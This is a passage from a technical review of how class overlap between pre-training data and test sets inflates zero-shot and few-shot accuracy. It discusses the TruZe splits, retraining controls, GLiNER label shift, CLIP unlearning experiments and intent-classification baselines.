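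To find the overlap, they ran I3D, a network trained on Kinetics-400, on every video in the three datasets and recorded the Kinetics classes it predicted. They also used a sentence encoder to find the Kinetics name closest to each class name. They then excluded a class from the test in any of these cases:

- Kinetics has the same class, such as "archery".
- Kinetics has a broader or narrower class. For example, "cricket shot" and "cricket bowling" both belong to "playing cricket".
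- The video predictions and the names lead to the same Kinetics class. I3D labels videos of "apply eye makeup" as "filling eyebrows", which is also the closest name.

They gave no numerical threshold for similarity, and made or confirmed many of the decisions by hand.

An earlier mapping based on names alone had missed the match between "typing" and "using computer", but I3D's predictions revealed it, so Gowda and colleagues excluded "typing". They kept "pizza tossing", which is reasonable, but a network that has learned to recognise dough and kitchens from "making pizza" may still have an advantage on that class.

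A different matching rule gives different counts. *Fairer Evaluation of Zero Shot Action Recognition in Videos* (Huang, Delany and Mckeever, 2021) looked for identical or similar class names and found that Kinetics-400 covered 61 classes in UCF101 and 28 in HMDB51.

Gowda and colleagues made every excluded class a training class. This left 31 test classes in UCF101 and 22 in HMDB51. Olympics had only three left, so they dropped it.

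### Zero-shot accuracy on TruZe

For comparison, they created ten random splits with the same numbers of training and test classes as TruZe, and ran every method on all ten. The table gives the average accuracy on the random splits, the accuracy on TruZe and the drop in percentage points.

| Method | UCF101, random → TruZe | HMDB51, random → TruZe | Drop on UCF101 | Drop on HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
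| Latem | 21.4% → 15.5% | 17.8% → 9.4% | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| SYNC | 22.1% → 15.3% | 18.1% → 11.6% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| BiDiLEL | 21.3% → 15.7% | 18.4% → 10.5% | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| OD | 28.4% → 22.9% | 30.6% → 21.7% | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| E2E | 46.6% → 45.5% | 33.2% → 31.5% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| CLASTER | 47.1% → 45.2% | 36.6% → 33.2% | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Every method did worse on TruZe. Because the number of classes was matched, the drop can't be due to a longer list of labels, but the classes in TruZe may be harder.

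TruZe also changes the training classes. About 49 of the 70 training classes in a random UCF101 split overlap with Kinetics, while all 70 do in TruZe. The effect shows in generalised zero-shot tests, where the training classes are also candidate answers. Across three methods, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.4 points on the test classes and rose by 0.7 to 5.0 points on the training classes. A method trained only on classes covered in pre-training may also adapt less well to unfamiliar ones, which would lower its TruZe score even if overlap had not inflated its score on the random split.

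### Two controls for harder classes

If the TruZe test classes are simply harder, accuracy should also fall for a model that never benefited from overlap. Gowda and colleagues provide two comparisons that test this.

The first uses improved dense trajectories, an older way of describing videos that tracks points and summarises their motion with fixed formulas, so it has no pre-training classes. With these hand-crafted features, several methods scored about the same on TruZe as on five random splits, but with I3D features they scored clearly lower on TruZe. This suggests that the TruZe classes are not much harder in themselves.

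However, Gowda and colleagues show the result only as a bar chart and describe the change as negligible. They described the classes with hand-made attributes, which exist only for UCF101, so the control doesn't cover HMDB51. Methods that use hand-crafted features also tend to be less accurate, so they have fewer points to lose when the classes get harder.

The second comparison is E2E, whose developers had already excluded Kinetics classes that resembled the test classes before training their network. E2E dropped by only 1.1 points on UCF101 and 1.7 on HMDB51. If harder classes cost every method the same number of points, the inflation of another method $m$ is roughly

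$$\text{inflation}_m \approx \big(A_m^{\text{random}} - A_m^{\text{TruZe}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{E2E}}^{\text{random}} - A_{\text{E2E}}^{\text{TruZe}}\big)$$

| Method | UCF101: estimated inflation | Share of drop due to harder classes | HMDB51: estimated inflation | Share of drop due to harder classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latem | 4.8 points | 19% | 6.7 points | 20% |
| SYNC | 5.7 | 16% | 4.8 | 26% |
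| BiDiLEL | 4.5 | 20% | 6.2 | 22% |
| OD | 4.4 | 20% | 7.2 | 19% |
| CLASTER | 0.8 | 58% | 1.7 | 50% |

On this estimate, harder classes account for about a fifth of the drop for the first four methods, but half or more of it for CLASTER. CLASTER also used I3D features, but its drop was small, so methods that start from the same pre-trained network can benefit from overlap to very different degrees.

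Harder classes may lower a weak method's score by fewer points than a strong one's. E2E lost 2.4% of its score on UCF101 and 5.1% on HMDB51. If the first four methods lost the same proportions to harder classes, that would explain only 8% to 18% of their drops. Chen and Huang (2021), in *Elaborative Rehearsal for Zero-shot Action Recognition*, add that E2E excluded classes too leniently and left some test classes in its pre-training. Part of E2E's drop could then come from an inflated original score, in which case harder classes would explain even less of the other methods' drops.

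The estimate is imprecise because TruZe is a single split. *Telling Stories for Common Sense Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (Gowda and Sevilla-Lara, 2023) reports that E2E's accuracy on random halves of UCF101 varied with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The TruZe classes might suit E2E and be several points harder for the other methods. On UCF101, the hand-crafted features make this less likely, so most of the drop for the older methods is probably inflation. On HMDB51, the estimate depends on E2E alone.

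### Conflicting evidence on HMDB51

Huang and colleagues compared overlapping and clean classes within the same test. Their UCF101 tests had 25 classes of each kind, and their HMDB51 tests had 12 overlapping and 13 clean ones. They repeated each experiment with 30 random splits and measured the advantage of the overlapping classes relative to the average of the two accuracies:

$$\text{overlap gain} = \frac{A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A_{\text{overlap}} + A_{\text{clean}})}$$

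For example, the five-point difference between accuracies of 25% and 20% is a gain of 5/22.5, or 22%. Huang and colleagues then subtracted the gain of the same method with hand-crafted features, which removes the part due to the overlapping classes being easier.

On UCF101, networks trained on Kinetics gave extra gains of 19% to 51% when the methods described classes with attributes. With word vectors, four of the five methods had extra gains of 24% to 39%, while the fifth lost 12%. These results agree with those from TruZe.

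On HMDB51, only BiDiLEL had a positive extra gain with Kinetics networks. For the other methods, including versions of Latem and SYNC, the advantage of the overlapping classes was no larger with a pre-trained network than with hand-crafted features. Huang and colleagues suggest that HMDB51's videos, which often have several actors and cluttered backgrounds, may differ too much from those in Kinetics for the shared classes to help.

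Huang and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with TruZe, where Latem lost 8.4 points on HMDB51 and SYNC lost 6.5. If Huang and colleagues are right, most of those losses came from harder classes, but then E2E should also have lost more than 1.7 points. Differences in the two studies' lists of overlapping classes and text encoders may explain part of the conflict. Running the hand-crafted features on TruZe's HMDB51 split, with class names in place of attributes, would be a direct test.

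Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of overlap. They ran BiDiLEL on earlier random splits and on their own splits, which had more overlapping classes but the same number of test classes. The network was C3D, pre-trained on another video collection, Sports-1M.

| Test | Overlapping share | Hand-crafted features | C3D features |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, attributes | 35% → 50% | 16.6% → 16.5% | 20.5% → 22.8% |
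| UCF101, word vectors | 35% → 50% | 15.4% → 15.1% | 18.9% → 19.6% |
| HMDB51, word vectors | 33% → 48% | 16.4% → 16.0% | 18.6% → 20.6% |

Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.3 points with the pre-trained network and fell slightly with hand-crafted features, so the added classes were easier only for a network already trained on them. This is good evidence that overlap inflates accuracy, including on HMDB51, but the pre-training data was Sports-1M rather than Kinetics.

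### Few-shot results

Gowda and colleagues also tested three few-shot methods, which assign a video to one of five classes, given one to five labelled videos of each. The table compares the standard split from earlier work with a few-shot version of TruZe.

| Method | UCF101, 1 shot | UCF101, 5 shots | HMDB51, 1 shot | HMDB51, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D-PN | 57.1% → 50.9% | 78.2% → 75.4% | 38.1% → 28.8% | 57.4% → 49.1% |
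| ARN | 66.3% → 61.2% | 83.1% → 80.2% | 45.5% → 31.9% | 60.6% → 53.2% |
| TRX | 77.5% → 75.2% | 96.1% → 93.5% | 50.5% → 33.5% | 75.6% → 61.5% |

The largest drop on UCF101 is 6.2 points, for C3D-PN at one shot. On HMDB51 it is 17.1 points, for TRX at three shots.

These drops are much weaker evidence of inflation than the zero-shot ones, because the baseline is one standard split instead of an average over matched random splits. The HMDB51 tests have only ten test classes, so a few unusually hard classes could lower the score a lot. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, the averages of two random sets of ten classes would typically differ by about 7 points. Most of the HMDB51 drops for C3D-PN and ARN are between 7 and 9 points. TRX's drops are at least twice the typical difference, but all three methods were tested on the same ten classes, so their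 results don't independently confirm each other.

Gowda and colleagues also report no few-shot control with hand-crafted features or with a network like E2E's. They don't state which data each few-shot network was pre-trained on, and overlap with Kinetics can inflate scores only for networks that learned from Kinetics.

With five examples per class instead of one, C3D-PN's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.8 on UCF101, but only from 9.3 to 8.3 on HMDB51. These results don't show whether the drop comes from removing the overlap or from using harder test classes. Overlap in label names matters less with more examples, but these methods compare videos with other videos, not with label names. At five shots, a network still benefits from having learned features for a particular action, and hard classes are still hard.

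### Changes of order on UCF101

CLASTER beats E2E on the random splits (47.1% to 46.6%) but trails it on TruZe (45.2% to 45.5%). A researcher choosing between them for unfamiliar actions would therefore pick CLASTER based on the random splits but E2E based on TruZe.

However, the gaps are only 0.5 and 0.3 points. With 31 test classes, a gain of about 9 points on a single class would close the gap on TruZe. The order does not change on HMDB51, where CLASTER leads on both kinds of split.

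On UCF101, the three oldest methods rank SYNC first, Latem second and BiDiLEL third on the random splits, and in the reverse order on TruZe. Less than one point separates first from third in either case, so a statistical test on paired results is needed to tell whether such small reversals are real. Gowda and colleagues infer from the unequal drops that the reported improvements of some earlier methods may come from overlap. OD lost 5.5 points on UCF101 while CLASTER lost 1.9, which supports this inference better than the changes of order do, but OD trails CLASTER by a wide margin on both kinds of split.

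### Later use of clean splits

Researchers still report results on TruZe, but they don't always describe the same split. Gowda and Sevilla-Lara list 67 training and 34 test classes for UCF101 instead of 70 and 31, yet repeat the earlier score of 22.9% for OD. Either the class counts are wrong or their table mixes results from two different tests.

A more basic limitation is that TruZe excludes only classes covered by Kinetics-400. *Is Temporal Prompting All We Need For Limited Labeled Action Recognition?* (2025) reports 79.6% on UCF101 and 48.6% on HMDB51 for TP-CLIP, far above E2E's 45.5% and 31.5%. TP-CLIP builds on CLIP, whose internet training data probably include captioned pictures of people tossing pizza dough and of many other TruZe test classes. The paper describes its pre-training dataset as having no classes in common with the tests, but this is difficult to establish for CLIP's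 training data. The high scores may reflect better methods, broader pre-training or both, and TruZe cannot separate the two effects.

Chen and Huang chose test classes from a later version of the pre-training dataset. Kinetics-600 added new actions to Kinetics-400, and 220 new classes remained after they removed those that had only been renamed or split. They trained on the 400 old classes and made three random splits of the new ones, each with 60 validation and 160 test classes. The standard deviation of their model's accuracy across these splits was 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 on UCF101 and 4.6 on HMDB51. Having more test classes makes small differences easier to detect.

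Their best model scored 42.1% on this test. A simple classifier scored 31.8% when trained on one labelled video per class and 45.0% when trained on two. But the 42.1% also depends on a second network, which was trained to recognise objects from about 21,000 ImageNet classes. Without that network in either training or testing, the model scored 31.0%. Checking the test actions only against Kinetics would miss any overlap with those object classes.

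Another way to get a larger test set is to pool the valid test classes from all the benchmarks, as *Zero-Shot Action Recognition with Transformer-based Video Semantic Embedding* (2023) proposes.

Intent datasets often have enough clean classes for many different test sets. TruZe uses all of its clean classes in one split, but Banking77 has 74 intents whose names don't overlap with PIE's training data, and each test needs only 27. One could draw 1,000 test sets from those 74 intents and another 1,000 from all 77, then compare PIE's average accuracy on each group. Repeating this with the paraphrase encoder that PIE started from would again control for the difficulty of the three overlapping intents. Every test would have 27 candidate intents, so the clean tests would not have a shorter label list, which could make them easier and hide the inflation. To cover overlap in meaning as well, one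 would first have to compare the utterances and exclude any intents that PIE had learned under other names.

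## Removing the overlap from the model

Researchers can also keep the test fixed and change what the model has learned. Every version of the model then classifies the same queries using the same candidate labels, so a shorter label list or harder test classes cannot explain a change in score. However, removing classes from a model usually removes other useful knowledge too.

### Retraining without the overlapping classes

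The most direct way to remove the overlap is to train a model from the start without the overlapping classes. Brattoli, Perona and colleagues (2020) trained E2E this way in *Rethinking Zero-shot Video Classification*. This may be why E2E lost so little accuracy on TruZe. E2E turns a video clip into a vector and picks the test class whose name has the nearest vector. The name vectors come from Word2Vec, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. E2E's training videos came from Kinetics-700, a later version of Kinetics with 541,624 videos of 700 actions.

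Brattoli and colleagues removed a training class $c$ if its name was almost the same as that of any test class:

$$\min_{t \in Y_{\text{test}}} d(c,t) < 0.05$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance between the two name vectors. The threshold is 0.05 because most distances were either very close to 0 or above 0.1. The rule removed 36 classes close to UCF101 or HMDB51 and left 664. A stricter version also removed 59 classes close to ActivityNet, a collection of 200 everyday actions, and left 605.

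By the rule's standard, those 59 classes did not overlap with UCF101 or HMDB51, so removing them should have made little difference on these two tests. The table shows results for two network designs.

| Network | Test | 664 training classes | 605 training classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | UCF101 | 48.0% | 44.1% | −3.9 |
| R(2+1)D | HMDB51 | 32.7% | 29.8% | −2.9 |
| C3D | UCF101 | 43.8% | 41.5% | −2.3 |
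| C3D | HMDB51 | 24.7% | 25.0% | +0.3 |

Accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons. Some of the 59 removed classes may have resembled test classes under quite different names, and the model also had fewer actions to learn from. Removing the 36 overlapping classes could have lowered accuracy for the same reasons. At a rate of 3.9 points for 59 classes, removing any 36 classes would lower accuracy on UCF101 by about 2.4 points. The results tables don't include a model trained on all 700 classes, so they don't show how much removing the 36 changed accuracy.

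A control therefore has to remove equally many unrelated classes. Let $A_{-O}$ be the accuracy of a model trained without the overlapping classes, and $A_{-R}$ the average accuracy of models trained without the same number of randomly chosen, unrelated ones. Then

$$\text{inflation} \approx A_{-R} - A_{-O}$$

The comparison is between models trained on the same number of classes, so it leaves out the model trained on everything. The classes removed for each model should also contain about the same number of videos. Matching only the number of videos would not be enough, because Brattoli and colleagues found that E2E did much better when the same number of videos came from more classes.

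This design takes a lot of compute for video. E2E trained for 150 passes over its data, or about 77 million short clips in total if the classes are equal in size. Training one model without the overlapping classes, plus five random controls, would take six such runs.

Retraining an intent encoder takes much less compute. Sung and colleagues trained PIE on only 39,117 utterances and had already retrained it several times to test its losses. They could retrain it without any utterance whose intent name matches a test label, then compare the result with versions trained without the same number of utterances from other intents. Removing only the intent names would not be enough, because PIE would learn almost the same association from the utterances' pseudo intents. It would also help to report accuracy on the overlapping test classes separately. Without "play music" in its training data, PIE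 might also get worse at "add to playlist", because it would lose ordinary transfer between related classes.

Removing classes from the last stage of training does not remove what the model learned earlier. Brattoli and colleagues compared E2E with a model that used a fixed network, pre-trained on Kinetics-400, and learned only the final step from the 664 classes. The fixed network had already learned many of the test actions, but the model scored only 26.8% on UCF101, against 43.0% for E2E with the same number of clips per test video. In this comparison, training the whole network helped far more than any overlap did.

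### Training sets with more or less overlap

Golde and colleagues compared training sets that differ in how closely their entity types match those in the test. They trained GLiNER on five synthetic or automatically annotated datasets. GLiNER takes a list of entity types and marks the words in a sentence that belong to any of them. They tested it on seven benchmarks: film queries, restaurant queries and the five domains of CrossNER. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted entities that are correct with the share of real entities that the model finds.

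| Training set | Sentences | Entity types | Mentions per sentence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 3,437,600 | 500 | 2.6 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 972,600 | 242,900 | 0.8 | 38.0 |
| NuNER | 971,800 | 192,100 | 4.5 | 55.1 |
| PileNER | 45,900 | 12,600 | 20.5 | 56.8 |
| AskNews | 49,400 | 12,600 | 20.2 | 58.5 |

The last three contain more than 80% of the test types and give the best scores. Within each training set, GLiNER also did better on the test types that the set covered than on the others. The exception was LitSet, where it did better on uncovered types than on covered types with fewer than 100 training examples. Golde and colleagues attribute this to LitSet's sparse annotation, which leaves many entities unmarked. For covered types, F1 rose by about 4 to 8 points with every tenfold increase in mentions.

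These comparisons don't isolate overlap. Covered types may be easier, because a common type such as "person" is likely to appear in any large training set. The training sets also differ in how densely they are annotated. Most models were trained on the same number of sentences (60,000 steps of eight), but PileNER has 20.5 labelled mentions per sentence, so its model was trained on about 26 times as many mentions as the LitSet model. The AskNews model had extra training because it started from the finished NuNER model. Across individual test types, the correlation between Familiarity and F1 was between 0.30 and 0.52, so Familiarity accounts for about 9% to 27% of the variation in F1.

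Golde and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by dividing NuNER and PileNER into subsets with low, medium or high label shift, where low shift means that the training types are close to the test types. They compared the name of each training type with every test type, then ranked the training types by their highest similarity to any test type and, separately, by entropy, which reflects how the similarity is spread over all the test types. The table gives F1, with Familiarity in brackets.

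| Training set and ranking | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuNER, entropy | 45.8 (0.806) | 33.6 (0.630) | 28.0 (0.530) |
| NuNER, highest similarity | 42.5 (0.865) | 30.9 (0.637) | 23.7 (0.364) |
| PileNER, entropy | 45.8 (0.880) | 30.8 (0.534) | 33.3 (0.596) |
| PileNER, highest similarity | 43.5 (0.896) | 26.2 (0.551) | 29.8 (0.389) |

On NuNER, F1 fell steadily as the training types became less like the test types. On PileNER, the high-shift subset scored higher than the medium-shift one under both rankings. The entropy ranking partly explains its own result, because its "high" subset was more familiar than its "medium" one. Under the highest-similarity ranking, the medium subset was clearly more familiar but still scored 3.6 points lower, so something other than familiarity must have affected the result.

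Subset size is a likely explanation. If a subset kept 1% of the types, as in an example from Golde and colleagues, about 1,900 would remain from NuNER but only 126 from PileNER. A few frequent or well-annotated types could then determine the score. The low-shift subsets probably also had more mentions, because the test types include common ones. Golde and colleagues trained on every subset for 10,000 steps, which equalises the amount of training but not the variety of examples.

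Comparing the subsets with the full datasets shows roughly how much these other factors matter. Models trained on the best low-shift subsets, which kept the types closest to the test, scored 9.3 points below those trained on the full NuNER and 11.0 below those trained on the full PileNER. Fewer types and a sixth of the training steps must explain most of that loss. A better-controlled experiment would give every subset the same number of types, mentions and sentences, and repeat the selection several times. Even so, the low-shift models beat the high-shift ones by 12.5 to 18.8 points in all four comparisons, which is good evidence that closely related types raise scores. The high-shift models still reached 56% to 73% of the low-shift F1, so much of what GLiNER learns carries over to less familiar types.

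### Unlearning classes in CLIP

Retraining requires the original data, which developers of large models often do not release. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, is an important case because researchers use it widely for few-shot tests. Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024), in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, found that CLIP without further training beat the latest few-shot methods on standard benchmarks. But the searches that produced CLIP's training data used 500,000 different queries, so the data probably included most of the test classes.

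Machine unlearning is an alternative that changes a trained model so that, ideally, it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Kravets and colleagues used a method called selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the classes to be forgotten than for other knowledge.

The method first estimates the importance of each weight $\theta_i$ from how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to small changes in it:

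$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

It computes this once on the images to forget, giving $F_{f,i}$, and once on images whose classes the model should retain, giving $F_{r,i}$. It then updates the weight:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{F_{r,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_{f,i} > \alpha F_{r,i} \\[2mm] \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

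The constant $\alpha$ sets how specialised a weight must be before the method shrinks it, and $\lambda$ controls how much the weight shrinks. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 20 times as important for the forgotten classes shrinks to a twentieth of its value, while one that is five times as important stays the same.

Kravets and colleagues unlearned seven datasets one at a time, including collections of flowers, cars and birds. Computing the gradients took under 90 seconds per dataset on one graphics card. To check for wider damage, they measured zero-shot accuracy on five other datasets, where it fell by an average of 0.6% to 3.2%. They then gave the unlearned model 1 to 16 labelled images per class and tested 13 existing few-shot methods.

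Most of these methods keep CLIP's weights fixed and learn a small addition. CoOp, for example, learns vectors that replace the words "a photo of a" in front of the class name. The table shows results for CoOp, six other existing methods and SEPRES, a new method by Kravets and colleagues, averaged over all datasets and numbers of shots.

| Method | Original CLIP | After unlearning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
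| CoOp | 71.5% | 15.4% | −56.1 |
| CLIPLora | 75.0% | 19.2% | −55.8 |
| PromptSRC | 74.7% | 20.1% | −54.6 |
| CLIPAdapter | 65.4% | 4.4% | −61.0 |
| KgCoOp | 69.2% | 6.8% | −62.4 |
| TaskRes | 65.3% | 9.4% | −55.9 |
| SEP | 75.2% | 21.5% | −53.7 |
| SEPRES | 75.4% | 56.4% | −19.0 |

The abstract gives an average drop of 55% for the 13 existing methods, but in the detailed results the average drop for those 13 is 58 percentage points. It is 55 percentage points only if SEPRES is included.

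Unlearning also changed how some methods ranked. TaskRes trailed KgCoOp by 3.9 points on the original CLIP but led it by 2.6 after unlearning. PromptSRC overtook CLIPLora, although the gap was under one point both times. The largest change was between SEP and SEPRES, which scored almost the same before unlearning and 35 points apart afterwards. If the unlearned model is a fair stand-in for one that never saw the classes, the standard benchmark fails to show this difference.

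### Comparing unlearned models with models that never saw the classes

After unlearning, CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy is 3.5%, about four times the 0.8% expected from guessing. Accuracy below chance would be a possible sign of damage, so this figure doesn't show that unlearning went too far. The results table lists the average as 0.035 in a column of percentages, but the zero-shot row gives fractions. This is clear from CLIPAdapter's entries on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, which go from 0.080 without examples to 8.000 with one.

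Kravets and colleagues tested unlearning more directly. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all dogs, all birds or all vehicles. They also trained a model on all of ImageNet and then unlearned each group. If unlearning works as intended, the two kinds of model should behave alike.

| Group | Zero-shot, never seen | Zero-shot, unlearned | SEPRES, never seen | SEPRES, unlearned |
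|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 6.0% | 4.3% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Birds | 8.2% | 4.3% | 17.5% | 34.7% |
| Vehicles | 7.0% | 5.4% | 19.9% | 24.2% |

They concluded that unlearned models performed similarly to models that never saw the classes. On average, this is true for the 13 existing methods, which scored 7.0% on the unlearned models and 6.7% on the others. But these scores are so low that they leave little room for a difference to appear. SEPRES, the one method that learned much from the examples, did much better on the unlearned models. With 16 images per class, it scored 56.4% on the unlearned birds and 28.6% on birds the model had never seen.

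Zero-shot accuracy is lower after unlearning than for a model that never saw the classes, so unlearning removed too much. But SEPRES learns the classes more easily after unlearning, which suggests that useful knowledge remained. Both could be true if unlearning mainly broke the link between class names and images but left many of the image features intact.

The results for the original CLIP fit this explanation. The table gives accuracy with 16 images per class.

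| Method | Flowers | Caltech101 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPLora before unlearning | 98.0% | 96.0% | 86.2% |
| CLIPLora | 50.0% | 18.0% | 17.1% |
| PromptSRC | 50.0% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| SEP | 50.0% | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| TaskRes | 15.9% | 59.8% | 28.4% |
| SEPRES | 97.6% | 94.8% | 80.8% |

CLIPLora, PromptSRC and SEP adapt CLIP in different ways, yet they level off at almost exactly the same accuracy on each dataset. On Caltech101, going from 8 to 16 examples raised CLIPLora's accuracy by only 0.1 points. If the model simply lacked knowledge, the methods would not all level off at the same accuracy. One explanation is that unlearning gave many class names nearly identical embeddings, so methods that rely on the names cannot separate those classes however many images they get. TaskRes and SEPRES learn an extra vector for each class and add it to the name's embedding, which could restore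 the differences.

This explanation is inferred from the scores, but it is easy to test. One could compare the embeddings of the class names before and after unlearning, or train an ordinary classifier on the image features without using the names. If that classifier also reached about 95% on Caltech101, the image features would still be good, and the drop for CLIPLora would mostly reflect damage to the class-name embeddings.

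More aggressive unlearning gives another reason to treat these scores with caution. When Kravets and colleagues removed about 25% of CLIP's general knowledge along with the target classes, TaskRes's average score rose from 9.4% to 12.6%. Losing general knowledge should not make few-shot learning easier, so the scores must depend partly on which weights the unlearning method shrank.

The models trained from scratch don't provide conclusive evidence about the original CLIP, because they were trained on ImageNet alone and reached only 48% to 56% accuracy on the classes in their training data. The models trained without a group of classes also had fewer training images, and they did worse than the unlearned models on the remaining classes too.

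A matched control would test whether unlearning harms few-shot learning in general. Kravets and colleagues could take the model that had forgotten cars and use CoOp to teach it dogs, flowers or the actions in UCF101. The method had not used any of these as retained data for that model. If CoOp still learned them well, its drop on cars would be specific to the forgotten classes. The existing checks on other datasets measure only zero-shot accuracy, so they would miss a loss of the ability to learn.

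The drop of 55 or 58 points is therefore a poor estimate of inflation, but the study shows that methods with nearly equal scores on familiar classes can differ greatly when CLIP's class names are no longer reliable.

### Later unlearning tests

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget the visual styles in DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art, paintings and sketches. They trained its image encoder until a small classifier could no longer tell DomainNet pictures from random noise, and kept training it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve other knowledge. They used a better control, which had the same training on captioned images without the forgetting.

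| Zero-shot accuracy | Original CLIP | Control | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of six styles | 51.8% | 51.3% | 42.2% |
| 33 other datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Relative to the control, forgetting lowered scores by about 9 points on DomainNet and 4 on the other datasets. So only about 5 of the 9 points are specific to DomainNet, although some of the other datasets may contain similar styles. The method may also do more than imitate a lack of experience, since a model that had never seen a sketch could still tell it from noise.

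Son and colleagues chose not to unlearn the datasets on which they later compared methods. They argue that unlearning them would unfairly penalise methods that keep the model close to its original weights, because it damages those weights for the same datasets. This objection applies to most of the 13 methods in the study by Kravets and colleagues. But unlearning one dataset and testing on another does not measure the effect of having seen the test classes.

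Son and colleagues also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who retrained CLIP on natural photographs only. Its accuracy on other styles of picture fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet alone. This is more direct evidence that training on images similar to the test images raises CLIP's scores, but the experiment removed styles of picture rather than classes.

How much unlearning harms other knowledge depends heavily on the method. According to *Open Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (2026), an earlier technique lowered ImageNet accuracy by roughly 35% when it removed the style of paintings, while the paper's own method kept accuracy close to the original model's. Kravets and colleagues found similar differences among four methods they tried on dogs, cars and flowers. The method they chose reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 2.4% and lost 2.8% of other knowledge.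 Another, SalUn, reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero but lost 36% of other knowledge.

Zero-shot accuracy is still a common measure of forgetting. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) includes a version that counts how often the right label is among a model's top few predictions. *ICED* (2026), a newer method for CLIP, reports zero-shot accuracy on forgotten, retained and unseen data. This measure is not enough for a few-shot benchmark, because the SEPRES results show that a class with very low zero-shot accuracy can still be easy to relearn. The benchmark also needs to compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model that never saw the class learn it from the same examples.

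Researchers also still report results on classes the model saw in pre-training. *Recursive CLIP* (2026) reports 16-shot accuracy on ten standard benchmarks and tests unlearning in a separate experiment, so its few-shot scores still reflect what CLIP learned in pre-training.

### Training without external labels

For intent classification, a simpler comparison skips the second stage of pre-training. In *Revisit Few-shot Intent Classification with PLMs*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained two general language models, BERT and RoBERTa, directly on a few labelled utterances per intent. They compared them with versions first trained on external data, such as IsoIntentBERT, which was trained on the labelled intents of Clinc150. The table gives accuracy with five examples per intent and all of a dataset's intents as candidates. HINT3 comes from live chatbots, and MCID contains questions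 about Covid-19.

| Test | BERT, direct | BERT, Clinc150 first | RoBERTa, direct | RoBERTa, Clinc150 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 69.0% | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.1% |
| HINT3 | 60.7% | 60.3% | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| HWU64 | 75.1% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| MCID | 72.3% | 78.3% | 76.4% | 78.4% |

The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the total benefit of the external training, including any gains from overlap, transfer from related intents and general improvement in handling short requests. For BERT on HWU64 the difference is 3.2 points, so overlap with Clinc150 is unlikely to have added more than that, unless the rest of the training lowered accuracy.

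The largest gain is on MCID, at 6.0 points for BERT. Clinc150 appeared in 2019, before Covid-19, so it cannot have taught the model intents specific to the disease. Most of this gain must come from something other than shared classes. External intent training can therefore help considerably without overlap, so a gain from it is not in itself evidence of inflated results.

Zhang and colleagues then improved direct training with DFT++. This method uses GPT-J, a text-generating language model, to produce more utterances like the labelled ones, and trains the classifier on them without labels. It also trains a series of copies of the classifier, each learning from the previous copy's predictions. On Banking77, DFT++ overtook the two best externally trained methods at four examples per intent with BERT and at two with RoBERTa. With fewer examples, external training was still clearly better.

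Adding the Clinc150 training stage to DFT++ raised BERT's five-shot accuracy by 0.6 points on Banking77 and 2.5 points on HWU64. HWU64 shares everyday intents with Clinc150, such as asking about the weather, so the larger gain might come from this overlap or from the broader similarity between the two datasets. Repeating the Clinc150 training twice, once without the shared intents and once without the same number of unrelated intents, would separate these explanations.

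Direct training does not remove all overlap from the baseline. BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained on ordinary text that may have covered the same concepts. DFT++ also includes the name of each intent in its GPT-J prompt, so the method can use whatever GPT-J learned about that intent. Zhang and colleagues chose their method's settings using part of Clinc150, so external labels had some influence even though the classifier never trained on them.

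The comparison is also least useful when there are few or no labelled examples, which is when overlap in label names matters most. At K = 0 there are no labelled examples to train on, so direct training cannot produce a classifier to compare with PIE's zero-shot score. At one example per intent it can, but the benefit of external training is so large that it sets only a loose upper limit on inflation.

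## Shared and near-duplicate examples

Pre-training data can contain copies of individual test items even when it shares no labels with the test. Exact copies are easy to find with a text search, but paraphrases and cropped photographs are harder to detect.

### How a near-copy helps

Suppose that training moved "please play my favorite song" close to the label "play music", and the test includes "play my favorite song, please". Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the training and test sentences and $l$ the embedding of any label, all scaled to length 1. The similarities of the two sentences to that label can differ by at most the distance between the sentences:

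$$|a \cdot l - b \cdot l| \le \|a-b\| = \sqrt{2(1 - a \cdot b)}$$

If the sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.995, this limit is 0.1, so the two sentences get nearly the same score for each candidate label. If training raised the training sentence's score for "play music" more than 0.2 above its score for any other label, the test sentence must also be labeled "play music".

The copy gives the right answer only if it had the right label in training. An unlabeled copy may help the encoder represent the sentence, but it doesn't link the sentence to "play music". A copy with the wrong label makes the right answer less likely.

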